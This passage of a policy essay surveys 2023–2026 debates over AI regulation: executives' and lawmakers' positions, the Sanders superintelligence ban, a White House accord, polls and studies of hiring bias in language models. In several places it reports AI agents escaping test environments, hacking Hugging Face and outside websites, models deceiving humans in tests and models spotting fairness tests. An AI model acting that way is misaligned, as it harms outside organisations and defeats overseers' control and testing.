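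Two replies to Mistral's position came out in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so a model is already a product. An article in Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, warned that weak cybersecurity in a model passes down to the applications built on it. Fixing a fault once in the model would often be easier than asking many application makers to find it.

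In his 2024 letter *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng conceded that nobody had a defence against people retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. He concluded that it would be unfair to hold the model's developer liable for what those people did next. But the lack of a defence could also justify testing models for dangerous abilities before release, since rules on use can only punish people whom the authorities catch.

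The attack on Hugging Face poses a different problem for precision regulation. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had used them, so there was no application to regulate. Montgomery had told the Senate in 2023 that AI systems "are within our control today". Defenders of precision regulation now have to either treat testing inside a lab as a high-risk use or accept some rules on development. Mensch has softened his criticism of the AI Act. In March 2025 he still found it premature and too focused on technology, but he called it workable and thought Europe had bigger problems (Bertuzzi, 2025).

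### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner like Bengio and Hinton, went further than any of these executives. On the Sunday before the Bletchley summit, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said they were attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the industry instead of the public.

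LeCun thought frightened governments would write rules that only the richest companies could meet. Open models would then disappear, and a few companies on the American west coast and in China would control AI. He considered that outcome the real catastrophe. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that LeCun, like Gomez, thought hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from present ones, such as the exploitation of workers.

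Hassabis told CNBC on the Tuesday that he disagreed with most of the accusations and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into three groups: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and the long-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He said all three needed work, and that he didn't want the world to wait until danger was close before starting on the third. The next day, as the summit opened, he told Bloomberg that the accusations were preposterous.

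His answer addresses the complaint about distraction, because his list included bias. It doesn't address how strict rules would affect open models, which wouldn't depend on his sincerity. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, because Meta was one of the largest companies releasing open models.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis has changed his position. In late 2025 Anthropic published an account of a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported LeCun's claim that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get rules that would hurt open models. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. He had already briefed the Trump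 administration and the heads of other labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). LeCun's concern could apply to this body too if the big labs had much say in its standards.

### Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence

LeCun is unalarmed partly because he believes that training language models will never produce human-level intelligence. In 2023, according to Gizmodo, he said that no existing system could learn as well as a cat, and compared regulating AI then to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

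LeCun thinks language models lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what its actions will cause. People plan by imagining the results of several possible actions and picking the one they like best. He argues that a system that can't predict those results can't plan reliably, however fluently it writes. He also thinks language is comparatively easy, and that this is why models can pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot.

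LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which aims to build world models from video. Kahn (2026) explained in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that the company's systems would work with objects and concepts instead of predicting every pixel. For example, a system should predict that a cup sliding off a table will fall, but the exact pattern of reflections hardly matters.

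If he is right, more computing power alone won't produce Amodei's "country of geniuses", and a law aimed at ever larger language models may target the wrong technology. His departure from Meta makes it harder to dismiss this view as the company's line, although his new company depends on his being right. He said his doubts about language models had made him unpopular at Meta, and that its decision to concentrate on them helped push him out.

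Hassabis shares more of LeCun's doubts about current systems than their quarrel suggests. At the same Davos meeting in January 2026, he said these systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs. They still lacked good long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, among other things. But he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and had signed the extinction statement, so doubts about today's models don't have to lead to LeCun's conclusion. Amodei predicted faster progress at Davos, saying models would do all the work of software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two.

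Events later in 2026 count partly against LeCun. He had said in Davos that he could not imagine building agents that couldn't predict the consequences of their actions. By September, according to the Associated Press, leading labs' agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into outside websites, and OpenAI reported that its agents could do research tasks that take a skilled person several days. Either an agent can do a lot without a world model, or language models have picked up a partial one during training.

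But he would expect language models to do well at programming and hacking. The work is in text, and the computer shows at once whether a command has failed. Success there is little evidence that a model can act in the physical world or handle plans that take years to work out. The Associated Press also noted that an apparent breakthrough in mathematics had led to accusations that the AI had taken mathematicians' work.

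The attack on Hugging Face also shows that an agent doesn't need human-level intelligence to break into a company. LeCun's claim, if true, weakens the case for worrying about an early takeover by superintelligent AI much more than the case for worrying about cyberattacks.

### Huang, Zuckerberg and the case against alarm

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and in 2018 Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, according to a collection of executives' public statements published by the Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven because all it did was process data. But he also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without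 a human involved.

In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Huang took a phone call from President Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the warnings a hoax. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Huang praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger, but rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". Huang added that labs could pause if they felt their work was out of control. *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) quoted him calling such pauses "voluntary".

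Huang has a point about the predictions, because nobody can calculate the odds of extinction from past cases. People without a chip business to protect agree with him, including Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who told the Wall Street Journal in Mint that the discussion was "all based on speculation". However, the lack of good data makes very low estimates as doubtful as high ones.

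Ng estimated the chance of an AI takeover ending in extinction by splitting it into three steps. He put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at under 1%. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. If each step had a 10% chance instead, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The steps may also be connected, since a system clever enough to hide its goal would be harder for other systems to catch.

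People who reject the alarm also argue that it does damage. Ng says that students have avoided the field because they don't want to contribute to human extinction, and that AI could help with other grave risks, such as pandemics and climate change. In a letter to a California legislator, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), said the state's bill on catastrophic risk would hold back investment and weaken America's lead in technology. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei himself expects, delay could mean more deaths, though that is a stronger argument against a general slowdown than against testing a few models.

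At another conference that month, Huang argued that safety is a matter of engineering, not law. He said that people can control AI systems because people build them, and that customers will punish companies that sell unsafe ones. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg agreed. But OpenAI's engineers built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still did not have control of them during the attack. Aeroplanes are also products of engineering, and the law still requires manufacturers to get their designs approved.

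Huang's business depends on companies continuing to build AI quickly. On the day of Trump's call, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% as investors worried about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*.

On 15 September, Zuckerberg published a reply to the calls for a slowdown. He said each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, and that Meta had postponed its Muse model by several months for more safety tests and security reviews. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* noted that Meta had done so without asking its rivals to slow down. Zuckerberg expected users to abandon AI that didn't act as they intended, and companies to face serious legal and financial consequences if their models did harm. He also said Meta was using most of its computing power to serve users,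 which he considered safer than using it to advance its own internal systems.

This argument is more serious than calling the danger a hoax, and the delay, if it happened as he describes, shows that a company can act alone. But users' preferences protect users much more than they protect everyone else. A model that helped a customer make a biological weapon would be doing what that customer intended. Liability is better suited to such cases, although no company could pay for the damage in the worst of them. Postponing a release, like Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities, also doesn't make training any safer.

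### The rules they would accept

IBM has made the most detailed proposals against present harms. It asked Congress to require assessments and bias tests, and Colorado later imposed similar duties in its 2024 law on high-risk systems. Montgomery also testified that IBM had withdrawn its general-purpose facial recognition products, partly because of their risks.

Three weeks after the hearing, IBM attached conditions to the binding rules it supported. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, said the company wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns. It also wanted agencies to enforce the rules, with no private right of action, so people could not sue under the new law themselves. If an employer skipped the bias test, a rejected applicant would have to hope that an agency acted, or sue under older employment law without the test results that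 would have helped to prove the case.

Ng also supported specific rules. He told the Senate forum that lending software must not discriminate, asked for more money for the agencies that study AI's risks, and wanted a transparency bill for social media extended to any company that delivers content to a large audience. His focus on companies with large audiences could miss some discrimination, though, because a hiring tool used by only 50 employers could still screen a million applicants.

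Gomez saw "real room for regulation", but he described human verification mainly as a job for social networks and didn't say how a law should stop unsafe medical advice. Axios' *What they're saying* (2023) reported that he was most impressed by the UK's approach, which at the time relied on existing regulators. LeCun listed product regulation among the forces that would keep AI safe, but didn't name a particular rule in that exchange.

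Huang and Zuckerberg didn't base their September arguments on discrimination or hallucination, so accusing them of using those harms as an excuse would be unfair. But Zuckerberg relies on legal consequences, which only works if people harmed by a model can successfully sue its developer. IBM told the Senate in 2023 that existing law would mostly be enough for that, while Altman thought AI needed a new liability framework.

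## What policymakers want

Officials disagree about AI's risks much as executives do, but they can also write laws, run testing institutes and decide which AI systems governments buy. Some want to address the full range of harms at once, while others want to address catastrophic risks first. The Trump administration has resisted binding rules on either present harms or catastrophic risks. By the end of 2026, several politicians who had spoken up about discrimination in 2023 had joined a group concerned mainly with catastrophic risk.

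### The full range of harms

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Sara Jacobs and 21 other Democrats in Congress wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris, who was about to attend (Office of Sen. Markey, 2023). They noted that the summit would focus on "frontier AI" and its risks to biosecurity, cybersecurity and human control. They called these risks an important priority but asked Harris to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" and to use a roundtable on societal risks to discuss algorithms that affect access to housing, credit, jobs and education. They also pointed out that the communities AI was most likely to harm often had no representative in these conversations.

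Harris (2023) took their side the next day in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the US embassy in London. She described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as profound threats that demanded global action. If a faulty algorithm removed an elderly man from his health plan, she then asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

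Harris's question relies on two meanings of "existential". In the debate over AI, the word refers to threats to humanity as a whole, and an error in one man's insurance isn't one. But losing treatment could kill him, and Harris was asking why only deaths in large numbers should be treated as urgent. Her examples also weaken the argument that present harms can be put right later, because a court that releases and compensates the young father can't give him back his years in prison. Her question doesn't help anyone decide how to divide a limited budget between his case and a small chance of a disaster that kills millions. Harris avoided that choice by asking governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

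Harris was deliberately challenging the summit's agenda. A White House official told reporters that many people in the debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats" (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). Harris often responded by asking, "existential to whom?" Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and the summit's host, told her that evening that the speech was "incredibly significant".

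Harris also announced that the United States would set up its own AI Safety Institute to develop standards for testing models. Earlier that week, President Biden had signed an order that dealt with both kinds of risk. It required AI developers to give the government their safety test results and created a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. But Congress didn't turn the order into law, and Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office in 2025.

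### Catastrophe first

Sunak organised the Bletchley summit around the most capable models. In a speech a week before it, he said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over this. He founded the UK's AI Safety Institute to test new models, but he didn't want to rush into regulation. His focus on catastrophic risk led to research and testing but few legal duties for companies.

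Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban superintelligent AI. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asked about lost jobs, surveillance, teenagers who befriend chatbots, the electricity that data centres use, and robot soldiers before he raised the danger that humans could lose control of the planet. On 3 September 2026 he put forward a bill to address that danger. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

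Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would then have to submit its plans to the department before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. The government would also have to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

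Sanders distrusts the AI companies but relies on their warnings. He told reporters that if the companies' leaders admitted they were losing control, letting them make their products more advanced was irresponsible. Some of the companies' employees agree with him. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quoted endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

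The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems well beyond human ability, so the permanent ban would begin at roughly the level most of them call AGI. The bill also prohibits "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans, which some existing models have done in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a strict regulator could apply these terms to many of them. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach".

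Other lawmakers who fear catastrophe want narrower rules. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 15 September, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. They argued that the incidents were warning shots and that Congress "may not receive another", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They asked for independent oversight because they didn't think companies should choose which incidents to disclose. John Kennedy, the Republican senator who had asked about a "berserk wing" in 2023, proposed requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

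On 19 November, 29 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote bills and arrange briefings after serious incidents. Seven of the 26 members who joined the three co-chairs were Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Casar, a member, wants the ban, but co-chair George Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one.

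Six signers of the 2023 letter to Harris, which asked for an inclusive definition of safety, belong to the caucus: Jacobs, Don Beyer, Yvette Clarke, Valerie Foushee, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan. The launch announcement from Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), covers catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security but not discrimination. Its focus shows which risks can attract Republican support, but it doesn't prove that the six have changed their minds. Lieu has held both concerns since 2023, when he signed both the letter and the extinction statement, and Clarke has repeatedly sponsored bills to make companies check automated decisions for bias.

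### From safety to security

Governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI summits after the 2023 meeting at Bletchley, which the UK called the AI Safety Summit. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, with more emphasis on economic development and wider access to AI.

At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said the text didn't adequately address national security.

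Three days later, Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the government stressed that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

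It's hard to tell how much this changed in practice. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work wouldn't change. If they were right, the institute had never done much about bias, and the government was now ruling out doing more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

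The UK chose to focus on harms that involve a criminal, an enemy or a dangerous system. These include present harms as well as future ones, because criminals already use AI for fraud and child abuse. A lender that unintentionally rejects too many Black applicants falls outside this focus. Other British regulators can still investigate such a lender under equality law, but they don't have the institute's access to the most capable models.

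The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the institute Harris had announced into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this voluntary guide to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. They can still test for bias, but the plan reduced the government's encouragement to do so.

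On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies should buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

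The truth-seeking principle is close to a rule against hallucination, so the administration pays some attention to present harms. But Harris used "bias" to mean treating some groups of people worse, while Trump's order uses it to mean a political slant in a model's answers. A model could give neutral answers about history and still score qualified women below men. If its developer adjusted the model to close that gap, someone with Trump's view might call the adjustment ideological.

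### The case against new rules

Trump has been blunter than Vance. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". These remarks are weak arguments, but his administration and its allies have better ones.

The most important argument against regulation is that if American law slows American companies while Chinese companies carry on, China could build the most powerful systems first, and American safety rules would not apply to those systems. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei accepts part of this argument and opposes a complete halt for a similar reason. But the argument only applies to rules that slow the most advanced research, which a bias test for hiring software would hardly affect. Competition with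 China can also be a reason to negotiate. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Opponents of new rules also worry about the cost of complying with them. If a law on high-risk systems cost every vendor $50,000 a year in tests and paperwork, that would be 0.005% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but 5% for a start-up with revenue of $1 million. The start-up might also have to repeat some of the work for each state with its own law. In March 2026, Scalise, Johnson and other House Republican leaders welcomed the White House's plan for a federal law in *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, promising innovators "much-needed certainty". Legislators can exempt small firms, but job applicants then have less protection if the employer buys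 its software from an exempt firm.

Opponents of new rules also argue that existing law already covers many of these harms. Trump said on 14 September that the government had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and Harris herself said in London that existing laws applied to AI companies. Opponents add that extra rules on bias could make accurate systems less accurate. If a job requires a licence that 60% of applicants from one group hold and 40% from another, a model that passed only licence holders, and all of them, would make no mistakes. Yet the ratio of the two groups' pass rates would be 0.67, below the 0.8 guideline. A developer afraid of lawsuits might pass some unqualified people to raise the ratio. In his December 2025 order against state AI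 laws, Trump alleged that Colorado's law creates this kind of pressure.

The example is less of a problem than it looks, because a genuine job requirement is already a legal defence. In April 2025 Trump also weakened the law his administration relies on by telling federal agencies to stop, as far as they legally could, using disparate impact to prove discrimination. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they first have to discover that a model disadvantaged their group, which is difficult if nobody has to test the model.

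House Speaker Mike Johnson gave another reason for restraint. He told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write rules for the most advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He wanted a partnership with the companies. The companies do know more about their models, and Amodei had similar doubts about detailed laws in 2023. But by the time Johnson spoke, several developers were asking Congress for rules.

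The administration does support some measures against catastrophe. Its 2025 plan called for the government to test advanced models for risks to national security, such as help with making biological weapons. In June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump ordered a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. His March 2026 framework also asked Congress to protect children and to prevent electricity costs from surging. But he rejects the idea that AI could escape human control, along with most binding duties on the companies that develop it.

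### Executives ask and the White House declines

In 2023 Harris was pushing technology companies to go beyond voluntary promises, which she called an initial step. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were themselves asking for more government oversight, while Trump was dismissing efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Washington was "pushing an open door" and that he had never known an industry or chief executive to ask for regulation (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026). Altman had already asked senators for a licensing agency three years earlier, and Congress had not created one.

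Congress was an obstacle as well as Trump. A bipartisan Senate group had recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but little came of it. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. The House was also about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

The companies disagreed about what Congress should pass, so legislators could not simply follow the industry's wishes. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

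Trump called the executives to the White House instead. On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and to ensure the models don't unintentionally hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor assesses them independently. A committee of the company's board receives reports from both and must make sure any problems are fixed.

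AP named Altman as OpenAI's signatory, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* named the company's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman seems more likely, since Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor. Amodei's proposal for evaluators with permanent, employee-level access would be much stricter. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases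 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The White House had adopted some of the measures the executives wanted, including outside audits, but left the executives to carry them out. Although Trump had spent the month dismissing fears of catastrophe, the dangers named in the accord are catastrophic ones, and none of its four commitments mentions discrimination or false output.

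Trump also signed an order that day requiring the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. When he told the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence", he seems to have meant AI in general, not the systems Sanders wants to ban.

### Lawmakers' complaints about the executives

The executives' warnings also annoyed many of the people they wanted to persuade. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, an Axios report of 24 October, Curi (2026) found lawmakers and White House advisers describing AI leaders as a political liability. Their main complaint was that executives both promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

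Lawmakers criticised AI executives for different reasons. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, thought they were failing to sell AI's benefits to the public. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Khanna was angry about the risks themselves. He accused executives like Altman of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits, and said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wanted his party to campaign on the industry's political money, data centres, and protection for workers and children. Curtis and Moreno might like executives to talk less about extinction, but that would give Khanna and Murphy no more reason to trust the executives.

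Administration officials objected to Amodei attending the September meeting without telling them that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told them on 8 October and published the news the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. That could be true, but the delay looks bad for a company that wants the law to require prompt reports.

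Anthropic also angered people with a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths. A senior Anthropic policy official later withdrew parts of the bill. Politico pointed out that California and other states already use death counts in their laws. Legislators need some threshold to decide which incidents trigger the strictest duties, and setting it at 50 deaths doesn't make 49 acceptable. But under that definition, the wrongful imprisonment and lost health care described in Harris's speech would never count as catastrophic, however many people they affected.

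### What the public worries about

Americans are uneasy about AI, but most polls don't ask them to choose between existential risk and present harms. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". Someone could say that because of a lost job, a false medical answer or a fear of extinction.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts about particular harms from AI. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, reports that 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. These results make it hard to argue that only activists care about present harms, but they don't show whether the same people would put those harms ahead of a catastrophe. Pew also carried out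 the surveys well before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

Local officials had similar concerns a little earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt unprepared to make decisions about it. Cities and counties buy software for policing and public services, so these officials are more likely to deal with a biased system than with one that escapes its developer's control.

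### After the November elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills and local construction at least as much as about extinction.

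The new majorities will still need Republican help. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Based on the November figures, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The safety caucus started with only eight House Republicans, including one of its co-chairs. Republican senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bipartisan bill to track AI's dangers. He wants to protect workers and children and to ensure that advanced models don't "blow up the internet and/or the world", but he told the Associated Press in September that he could speak only for himself.

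Democrats haven't agreed on a priority either. Crowell & Moring expects them to introduce bills on data centres, advanced models, cybersecurity, workers and civil rights. Khanna plans to propose a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, and Lieu wants a law on kill switches. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the most capable models, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Sanders said in December that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency.

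They also have to decide which committees will write the laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who signed the 2023 letter to Harris, supported a joint committee but lost the party's leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Without a special committee, bills on dangerous models and bills on discrimination will probably go to different committees, and one could pass without the other.

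States may move faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Congress has yet to decide whether a federal law should override the laws those states pass.

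## How well established each kind of risk is

Researchers can measure discrimination and false output directly, by giving a model thousands of job applications or checking its answers against known facts. They can't measure the risk of extinction this way, so the case that AI poses this risk rests on smaller failures and an argument about what more capable systems would do. The evidence on present harms is stronger, but some findings conflict.

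### Discrimination in hiring

Economists look for discrimination by sending employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tried this on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings, with the same education and work history in each pair, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

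The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white applicant, and in 443 only the Black applicant. In an earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications, recruiters at 108 large American companies favored white applicants by 1.6 points. If software with GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference screened a million Black and a million equally qualified white applicants, about 21,000 fewer Black applicants than white applicants would get an interview.

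Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could easily be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the old bias, but they didn't test this. They consider a preference for either group unfair.

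Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found smaller effects still. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, again changing only the names. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants side by side. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the one or two that would probably look significant by luck. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points, which could be chance. Applicants gained 0.11 places in the ranking just by being listed first, an effect about as large as any effect of race, or larger.

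Their study also gives a reason to be careful with results that show no bias. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal one either. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications varied in quality. For hiring, these tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported, but they weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty that large for lending or medical care.

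A name may also be too weak a signal to bring out a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models with differently worded job postings. Postings that emphasised stereotypically masculine traits, such as assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect size of 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means the difference always goes the same way. Wording that hinted some groups were unwelcome had a much larger effect on non-white candidates, between 0.646 and 0.758. But the models reacted mainly to an explicit label giving the candidate's race or sex. Most CVs don't include one, so it's hard to tell how much of this would happen in real hiring.

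All three studies tested general-purpose language models. Employers may instead use software trained on past hiring decisions, and better behaviour in chatbots is little evidence that such software has improved too. Outsiders can rarely test it, but a lawsuit in California may allow them to.

### The Workday lawsuit

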